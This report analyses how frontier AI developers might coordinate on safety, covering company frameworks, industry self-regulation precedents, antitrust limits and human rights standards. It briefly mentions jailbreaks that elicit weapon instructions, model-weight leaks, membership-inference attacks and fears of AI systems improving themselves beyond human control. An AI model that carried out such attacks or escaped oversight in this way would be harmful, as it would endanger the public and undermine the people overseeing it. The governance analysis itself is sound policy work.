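In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it may loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

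The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, OpenAI was still working on a way to codify its newer training safeguards, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets out the company's conditional promises. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer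 believe we have a significant lead".

If competitors have such models, or soon will, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, with delays if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all those competitors can show the risk is contained. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard it could adopt at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

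These promises don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, the case in which a careful company in the game earns only 1. Anthropic lists protections that it plans to maintain whatever others do, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to a delay in this case.

The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI's requirements stand until it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. When neither company can see what its rivals are doing, only OpenAI's clause binds it. OpenAI's approach is better suited to an industry where outsiders know so little, although it relies on OpenAI to judge fairly whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

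Anthropic once committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The game supports the worry about pausing alone. But every developer can consider itself careful, and if they all reason this way, nobody pauses. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The Seoul commitments, which both companies signed, made no exception for cases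 where competitors were careless.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of rival developers asked governments to help them coordinate. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

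The statement's signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control.

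Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. They said the developers wanted a neutral party, backed by government, to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. In terms of the game, the developers were asking for better detection and a reason to trust one another.

The signatures show that the worry extends well beyond one company, but they don't commit anyone to anything, and an employee could sign and go back to training a larger model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, only about 4% of the staff LinkedIn listed at the companies signed, and less than 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, though a much higher share of the best-known researchers did.

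Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described senior executives and researchers repeatedly urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

Companies can hold back alone for a while. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and described the decision as harmful to its competitive position. It has since proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs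 build more capable AI* (2026). These pauses don't show that a company could withstand a year behind its rivals.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have faced a similar problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

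Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to work on but didn't specify how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

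The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the toxic emissions they reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and type of production. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

The members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than comparable companies. This is consistent with what economists call adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to share the reputation of better ones. King and Lenox suggest that a common label can be a "smoke screen" that makes companies harder to tell apart.

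Members' improvement also sped up less than non-members' after 1990. In the company-level estimates, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 2 percentage points for members and about 11 for non-members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar companies, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't speed up its members' progress.

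Caution is also warranted because members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier, and because the statistical models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and Responsible Care may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it. It may also have improved things that emissions data don't measure, such as preparation for emergencies.

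### The nuclear operators' peer reviews

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor partially melted down. They recognised that any one company's actions affected all of them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's government regulator. The report lists INPO's membership as 27.

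INPO sends teams to each plant to watch how people work. The teams include staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like. Operators help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the reports are confidential, and INPO can go to the company's board if a plant doesn't fix its problems. Pressure from INPO can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown, and its ratings also affect insurance.

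Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that chief executives' involvement was the key to the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A poor INPO rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers who understand what it means.

US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before August 2010. This is good evidence that operators learned to run their plants better, but time in operation isn't a direct measure of safety. Executives representing every US nuclear station took part in INPO, so we also have no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had. According to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, the NRC was licensing and inspecting the same plants and could impose penalties.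 This makes the regulator's effect hard to separate from INPO's.

Peer pressure through INPO and the threat of action by the NRC probably worked best together. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator could argue with its peers, but it knew the NRC might step in next. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what a company is doing and act on it.

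### Which conditions AI shares with each industry

| | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | INPO | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every US nuclear operator | Six developers |
| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks | Each company | Visiting teams from INPO and other operators | Internal teams and an auditor the company hires |
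| What happens to a company that fails | Expulsion in theory, never used | Pressure from peers, then the NRC | No penalty in the text |
| Public evidence | Yearly emissions from each facility | Operating figures; reviews are confidential | No common measure yet |

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. Few companies are at the frontier, their chief executives deal with one another directly, and one company's accident affects them all, as the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in showed. A small group can also notice when a member isn't contributing more easily than an association of 160 companies.

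In other ways, AI developers are more like the chemical companies. The public tends to judge the industry as a whole, so a developer gains from joining a pledge even if it does little to keep its promises. Each developer also writes its own safety standards, much as chemical companies chose their own targets. King and Lenox could use a public database to compare chemical companies, but outsiders have no such database for comparing how dangerous different developers' models are. The accord could improve on Responsible Care here if its auditors are independent enough and publish enough.

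AI developers differ from nuclear operators most in how much they compete. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so one operator lost little by helping another run its plant safely. An AI developer that helps a rival fix its safeguards may also help that rival release a better model sooner. New AI developers can also enter the market without a licence like the one the NRC requires to operate a nuclear plant.

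Governments have some power over AI developers. The European Commission can fine them or restrict their models, and in 2026 the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models. But Nolan describes the US interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A penalty deters cheating only if a company can expect to avoid it by being careful, and companies can't expect that when restrictions are unpredictable.

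AI developers also have less time to strengthen an agreement. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it had more authority after senior executives reviewed it. AI companies release several generations of models in five years, so an agreement that gained authority as slowly would meanwhile have to cover models developed after it was written.

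## What competition law lets AI developers agree

If two developers are both neglecting safety, each might do better under an agreement to be careful. Cement makers have a similar problem with prices, since each is tempted to undercut the others, though all would earn more if nobody did. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop companies from agreeing not to undercut each other, because their customers would pay higher prices.

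A safety agreement can have the same terms as a cartel agreement. If developers agree to release new models less often, the public may get safer models. But the developers also spend less on keeping up with one another, and their subscribers wait longer for improvements.

### Agreements that courts condemn outright and agreements they weigh

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main standards courts use to judge whether a restraint is unreasonable.

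Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies lose, regardless of any good it did. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining an agreement's purpose and effects to decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They occasionally take a "quick look" instead when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would hurt customers.

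Under the rule of reason, greater public safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are similarly unlikely to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous. Developers would do better to argue that joint testing improves their products or helps customers choose between them.

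Both standards apply only when there is an agreement. A company can delay a model on its own initiative, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. To prove an agreement, a plaintiff must show more than that several companies behaved alike.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A White House invitation doesn't protect companies from prosecution or lawsuits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government officials gave oil companies no immunity.

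### Four ways safety cooperation can restrict competition

In a 2025 paper, Felstead identifies four antitrust concerns and considers output restriction the most interesting. It covers agreements to limit the development, production or availability of a product. An agreement among developers to delay their models, or to cap what the models can do, could fall into this category.

Two developers might fix prices with good intentions, for instance by agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford to keep testing them. A court would probably still condemn the agreement without considering that reason. Market allocation could also seem sensible, such as when one developer takes business customers and another takes consumers to avoid duplicating work.

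The last concern is the exchange of competitively sensitive information, such as future prices or release dates, which can help rivals coordinate without a formal deal. Such exchanges are hard to avoid in serious safety work. A developer that lets a competitor test an unreleased model also shows it how good the model is and roughly when to expect it.

Careful lawyers can keep prices and customers out of a safety agreement, but output and sensitive information are harder to leave out because some of the most useful safety measures involve delaying a model or showing it to a rival.

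### Five agreements in rising order of risk

| Hypothetical agreement | Standard a US court would probably apply | Statutory help |
|---|---|---|
| Developers warn one another about a newly found vulnerability | Rule of reason | Cybersecurity information-sharing law, for some vulnerabilities |
| They use a common evaluation method | Rule of reason | Joint research law |
| They adopt a minimum standard for protecting model weights | Rule of reason | Standards law, for the standards body |
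| None releases a model until it passes a joint test | Unsettled | None |
| All stop training for six months | Per se | None |

A developer might warn its rivals that a certain request makes its servers leak part of a model's weights. The warning would help them protect their products and reveal little about prices or plans, so it should easily survive the rule of reason. It may also be exempt from antitrust law altogether, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on it.

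It is unclear which AI flaws qualify for the exemption. It covers threats to an information system or the data on it, which fits a leak of model weights. But a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent may fall outside the exemption, because it endangers people rather than the computer. Felstead supports a bill drafted by the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges about any "frontier model risk". Until such a bill passes, developers who share a jailbreak must rely on the rule of reason. Limits on how recipients use a warning, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, would help their case.

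A common evaluation method is only slightly riskier. Two developers might design a test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then run it on each other's models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and its definition of research includes experiments and testing. Companies that notify the two federal agencies of their venture can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. If a venture had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $200 million instead of triple that amount.

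The guarantee applies to companies making or performing a contract, so an informal arrangement between two research teams might not qualify. It also doesn't cover exchanges of marketing or price information that the research doesn't reasonably require. Each developer should remain free to decide how to respond to a bad result, because an agreement on the response would go beyond research.

A minimum standard for protecting model weights might limit which employees can copy them and require special hardware to store them. The same statute guarantees that courts will judge standards bodies under the rule of reason, but it doesn't extend that guarantee to the companies that take part in their work. A court would mainly ask whom the standard shuts out. If only the largest companies could afford the hardware, a smaller developer could argue that they had raised its costs on purpose. An open-weight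 developer couldn't comply, because it gives its weights away.

Enforcing the standard can also create legal risk. If cloud providers and chip makers agreed to refuse business to developers who fell short, those developers could call the agreement a boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. The Coalition for Secure AI avoids most of this risk because its guidance is optional.

A joint rule against release is much harder to classify. Suppose six developers agree that none will release a model until it has passed the same test for biological misuse. A plaintiff would call this an agreement to keep products off the market, while the developers would call it a quality standard and point out that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar restraints. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court also made allowance for industries whose product couldn't exist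 without some agreement between competitors, such as sports, where teams must agree on the rules of the game. That comparison doesn't help AI developers much, because they already sell models without a joint release rule.

The developers' case would be stronger with an independent auditor and objective pass marks, and weaker if one company's failure could hold back another company's model. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of such a scheme, including one in which each developer hires the same auditor and pauses certain work when any developer's model fails. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor could help developers argue for the rule of reason, but that the arrangement may still work like a joint limit on output. The 1993 statute wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow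 exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review.

Each signatory to the Seoul commitments sets its own risk threshold. This is the main weakness of the commitments, but it also makes them easier to defend in court, because the companies have not agreed on a common limit. OpenAI's recent proposal for shared limits would fix the weakness but increase the legal risk.

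An agreed six-month halt to training is the clearest case of the five. The developers would be promising one another to stop improving their products, and a court would probably find that illegal per se. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a halt more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Some doubt remains even here, because no court has ruled on such a halt. No developer paused after a 2023 open letter asked them to stop for six months. A judge might be more lenient if the halt responded to a catastrophic danger that mostly threatened people who had never bought an AI product, but few company lawyers would want to test that in court. A statute requiring the halt would largely remove the problem, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

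### How companies can get protection in advance

A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only a present intention and does not bind state or private plaintiffs. In 2025 Felstead saw no legal barrier to AI developers requesting a letter, but suggested that they might fear the department would decline to say whether it would sue, which would leave them no safer and draw attention to their plans.

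Developers used to have more general guidance as well. In 2000 the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" in which they would presume a collaboration lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone would have helped the leading AI developers much if they acted together, but the guidelines' general approach might have, because the agencies promised to weigh even a normally forbidden restraint if it was reasonably necessary to a productive joint project.

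The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They later opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. They were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could make developers less afraid of the federal agencies, but courts could still disagree with the guidelines.

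Two other routes would give companies more protection in exchange for government involvement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that state governments can also authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The usual legal basis is state-action immunity, which requires a clear state policy and active supervision by the state. A state using this immunity would need officials who could judge whether a safety limit was too strict or too loose.

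The European Union's approach is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that improve production or promote technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, including those between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. It doesn't exempt agreements meant to limit output or fix prices, so an agreed halt to training would be risky in Europe too. But European developers have less need to agree on basic precautions, because the AI Act already requires every provider of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

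### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

The legal question became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

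Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because developers can already share vulnerabilities and test one another's models at little legal risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They can't agree to limit the pace of AI development without greater legal risk, and a waiver that covers conversations might not protect such an agreement.

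Three days after the essay appeared, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some members of Congress had been more receptive. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for much more than a waiver for conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they sought a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

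On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's essay and the favourable public replies it received the same day from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They also trace the alleged coordination to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees.

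The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, gave safety as a reason for the suit, and warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control it.

The suit was at its earliest stage when Huamani reported it on 19 September. The companies had not yet commented, and the nationwide class was still only proposed. The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove an agreement, since three executives who publicly praise a rival's essay haven't obviously promised to do anything. The July statement is even weaker evidence because, as thezvi points out, it didn't call for an immediate slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, but the plan described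 in Amodei's essay had mostly not begun.

Even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because they must pay lawyers to defend it and may have to hand over internal messages. A waiver from the agencies wouldn't have prevented this case, since the agencies can promise only that they themselves won't sue. Protection from lawsuits by subscribers would have to come from Congress or from one of the existing immunities.

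In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Chamber did not name the experts or give exact numbers, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll.

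One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly. This expert also warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred to leave the work to a standards organisation under existing law. A third thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation before models reach the market. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without one.

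Experts disagreed most sharply about whether safety can count in the companies' favour. One expert argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may stop courts from weighing harm to competition against other benefits, and that agencies lack the expertise to do it. If safety could excuse a restraint, other social goals might soon excuse restraints too. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. But if the expert is right about the decision, guidance could not protect a safety agreement from a private lawsuit.

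### Chilled cooperation or a sheltered cartel

Felstead argues for clearer protection but concedes that most safety cooperation is probably already legal. A developer's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and state officials who may ignore federal guidance. A joint test brings the company only a modest benefit, much of which goes to the public. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against a project that a court would have approved. In 2024, Anthropic asked US officials to clarify what companies could do together.

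It is hard to tell how much useful work the fear of antitrust liability has prevented, because nobody records the meetings cancelled on legal advice. It did not stop the Frontier Model Forum's members from signing their information-sharing agreement. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for shared warnings, tests and security standards, but not for an agreed slowdown.

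Opponents of an exemption worry about who would benefit from one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A leader that slows down along with everyone else keeps its lead, so Anthropic would profit even if Amodei is sincere.

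Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found a strong tendency towards concentration at the frontier, because a model costs a great deal to train and little to run for each extra customer. With so few companies, a secret limit on output would be easier to organise. Vipra and Korinek also note that concentration could improve safety, since companies under less competitive pressure may take more time over testing. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers and having regulators set quality and safety standards, instead of trusting a few large companies to restrain themselves.

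A narrow exemption for sharing vulnerabilities and test results would pose little of this danger, provided it excluded information about prices, customers and release dates. An exemption for joint slowdowns would be much riskier, because the companies would decide how long customers had to wait and could profit from the delay. At a minimum, someone outside the industry would have to set the conditions for starting and ending a slowdown.

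In November, Amodei (2026) moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined possible legislation, including testing, auditing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. It also listed steps that Anthropic was taking alone in the meantime. Neither approach requires a pact between rivals, but President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation in September.

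## Human rights in coalition texts and practice

Competition law protects people who buy AI products. It offers little to someone who has never used a model but loses welfare benefits because a model marked their claim as suspicious. The main international standard for how companies should treat such people is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011 after six years of research and consultation by Professor John Ruggie.

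### What the UN expects of companies

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility covers every internationally recognised right, from privacy and free expression to health and fair conditions at work, so a company can't choose which rights to respect.

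This is a standard of conduct, and national law determines whether a company that falls short is also liable. But the standard applies everywhere, even where the law requires less. A company also can't offset harm by doing good elsewhere. A developer whose model helps a ministry persecute journalists is just as responsible if the model also helps find new medicines.

A company needs a human rights policy, a due diligence process and a way to remedy harm. Suppose a developer plans to sell a model to a welfare agency that will use it to decide which claims to investigate for fraud. The developer's policy should be public and approved by its most senior people. It should also affect how the company runs. If sales staff earn a bonus for every government contract, whatever the customer plans to do, they will probably put the bonus ahead of the policy.

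Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for its effects on people's rights. For the welfare model, it would have four steps:

1. Assess the possible harm. Before signing the contract, the developer works out who could suffer and how. It consults claimants directly, or asks independent experts if it can't reach them. It pays particular attention to vulnerable groups, such as recent immigrants whose paperwork might look unusual to the model.
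2. Act on the findings. The developer gives a manager the authority and budget to fix the problems, for instance by having a caseworker check every flagged claim before payments stop.
3. Track the results. The developer measures how often the model wrongly flags people from different groups, and asks claimants as well as the agency how the system is working.
4. Tell people. The developer publishes enough about the problems and its response for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate.

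How much the developer must do depends on its part in the harm. If it trained the model on biased investigation records, it contributed to the harm and must stop doing so. If the agency built the fraud detector on a general-purpose model without the developer's help, the developer may be linked to the harm only through its product. It should then use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the agency does. If it has no leverage and can't gain any, it should consider ending the contract.

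A company that caused or contributed to a harm should also help remedy it, perhaps by compensating families who lost their benefits. A company that is only linked to the harm may help, but the UN doesn't require it to. This distinction matters for general-purpose models because a developer can often argue that its customer caused the harm.

Companies should also run or join a complaints channel that affected people can use directly. These people have no contract with the developer, so its customer support desk would be of little use to them.

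### Risk to people and risk to the company

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be undone.

This can reverse a company's usual priorities. For example, the developer might expect a day-long outage of the welfare model to cost it $2 million in refunds, but a fault that wrongly accuses 300 families of fraud to cost it only $100,000, because few of them could afford to sue. Ranking by cost to the company would put the outage first. Ranking by severity puts the false accusations first, because a family that has lost its home may never get it back, whereas the agency can process delayed claims the next day.

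A company may manage human rights risks through its ordinary risk system, as long as that system covers risks to people as well as to the company. A secure AI framework isn't enough by itself, because it helps a company find ways an attacker could make a system misbehave, and the welfare model could ruin those 300 families while working exactly as its owner intended.

### The Global Network Initiative

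Competing companies have built a coalition around human rights before. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008 with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as its founding companies. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, counts 22 founding members in all and more than 100 members by 2025. Members include civil society organisations, investors and academics, who help run it.

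GNI deals with freedom of expression and privacy, mainly when governments order companies to hand over user data, remove content or restrict communications. Its members commit to principles based on international human rights law and to more detailed guidelines for applying them.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) explains how the initiative checks on its member companies. A company assesses itself after its first year of membership, and an independent assessor then reviews it every two to three years. The assessor examines the company's policies and usually eight cases to see whether staff followed the policies under pressure. For example, if a government had demanded the identity of an account holder, the assessor would ask which agency made the demand, whether the agency followed its own country's law, and whether the company tried to narrow or resist it.

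Members from outside the companies suggest cases, and the assessor must explain any decision not to use one. A task force of members then decides provisionally whether the company is making a good faith effort to implement the principles "with improvement over time". GNI's board makes the final decision.

In the 2021–2022 round, assessors examined 11 companies, interviewed 114 people and reviewed 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). The companies included Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are half the members of the Frontier Model Forum. These three have accepted a kind of outside review that the Forum doesn't have.

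The review has serious limits. A company chooses and contracts its own assessor from an accredited pool. It may draft most of the answers and case studies, which the assessor then verifies. It may withhold information to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position, and the assessor needs the company's permission to include anything non-public in the report. GNI's lawyers also check every report for antitrust problems before members see it.

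Some of this secrecy protects users, and the assessor must disclose whether missing information materially affected the assessment. But the public sees little of the evidence, and a company that makes a good faith effort can still fail many people.

Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies, found that the largest were stagnating on human rights and in some cases becoming less transparent. Microsoft, a founding member of GNI, came top with 50%, the same score as in 2022. This suggests that a company can help found a rights coalition and still have policies that fall well short on human rights. The index doesn't measure how people fare under those policies, so it can't show whether GNI has prevented abuses.

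### UN guidance on generative AI

The Global Network Initiative's (GNI's) rules predate chatbots, but governments can make much the same demands of a chatbot company as of a social network. An official could order a developer to hand over a dissident's conversations or to stop its model from answering questions about a massacre. GNI's *News & Media Releases* page lists an account, posted in November 2026, of a members' learning call on government demands of AI.

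The UN human rights office has covered a wider range of harms through B-Tech, its project on technology companies. *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (UN B-Tech Project, 2023) introduced three papers that apply the Guiding Principles to generative AI. One, a taxonomy, connects the harms to existing human rights. For example, a fake sexual image can violate the right to privacy, and false information about where to vote can interfere with the right to take part in public affairs. A developer can therefore start assessing its models without first inventing a new ethical code.

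A developer can't foresee everything millions of customers will do. Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too many business relationships to examine them all may start with the areas where harm to people is most likely to be serious. A model developer could sensibly start with sales to police forces and welfare agencies.

### Rights in the coalition texts

The Coalition for Secure AI's *OP Charter* (2024) protects privacy against attackers. It lists membership inference as a threat, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If an HIV clinic trained a model on its patients' records, an attacker could use this to learn that someone was a patient there. Preventing such attacks protects an important right, but it doesn't help patients who never agreed to let the clinic train a model on their records.

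CoSAI excluded bias, misinformation and hateful content from its scope, along with the generation of malware and phishing messages, which security engineers would also consider harmful. The exclusion therefore applies to harmful output in general, as distinct from attacks on AI systems, and doesn't single out human rights. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the seats for outsiders on its technical committee go to academic, non-profit and government bodies, so a rights organisation could in principle get one.

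The UN's severity test partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's focus on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people and nobody could undo the deaths. But companies must still address their less severe harms, and the Forum's mandates leave its members to do that elsewhere.

Commitment seven of the 2023 White House text, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks, is more explicit about rights. It mentions harmful bias, discrimination, privacy and the protection of children, and includes support for the staff who work on these issues. But a company could publish a good paper on bias in hiring while selling a biased hiring model, without clearly breaking its promise.

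The Seoul signatories also promised to prioritise research on societal risks, but their text doesn't single out discrimination or privacy. A company could set a risk threshold for mass surveillance, but it doesn't have to. Signatories should also explain whether and how civil society and the public take part in their risk assessments.

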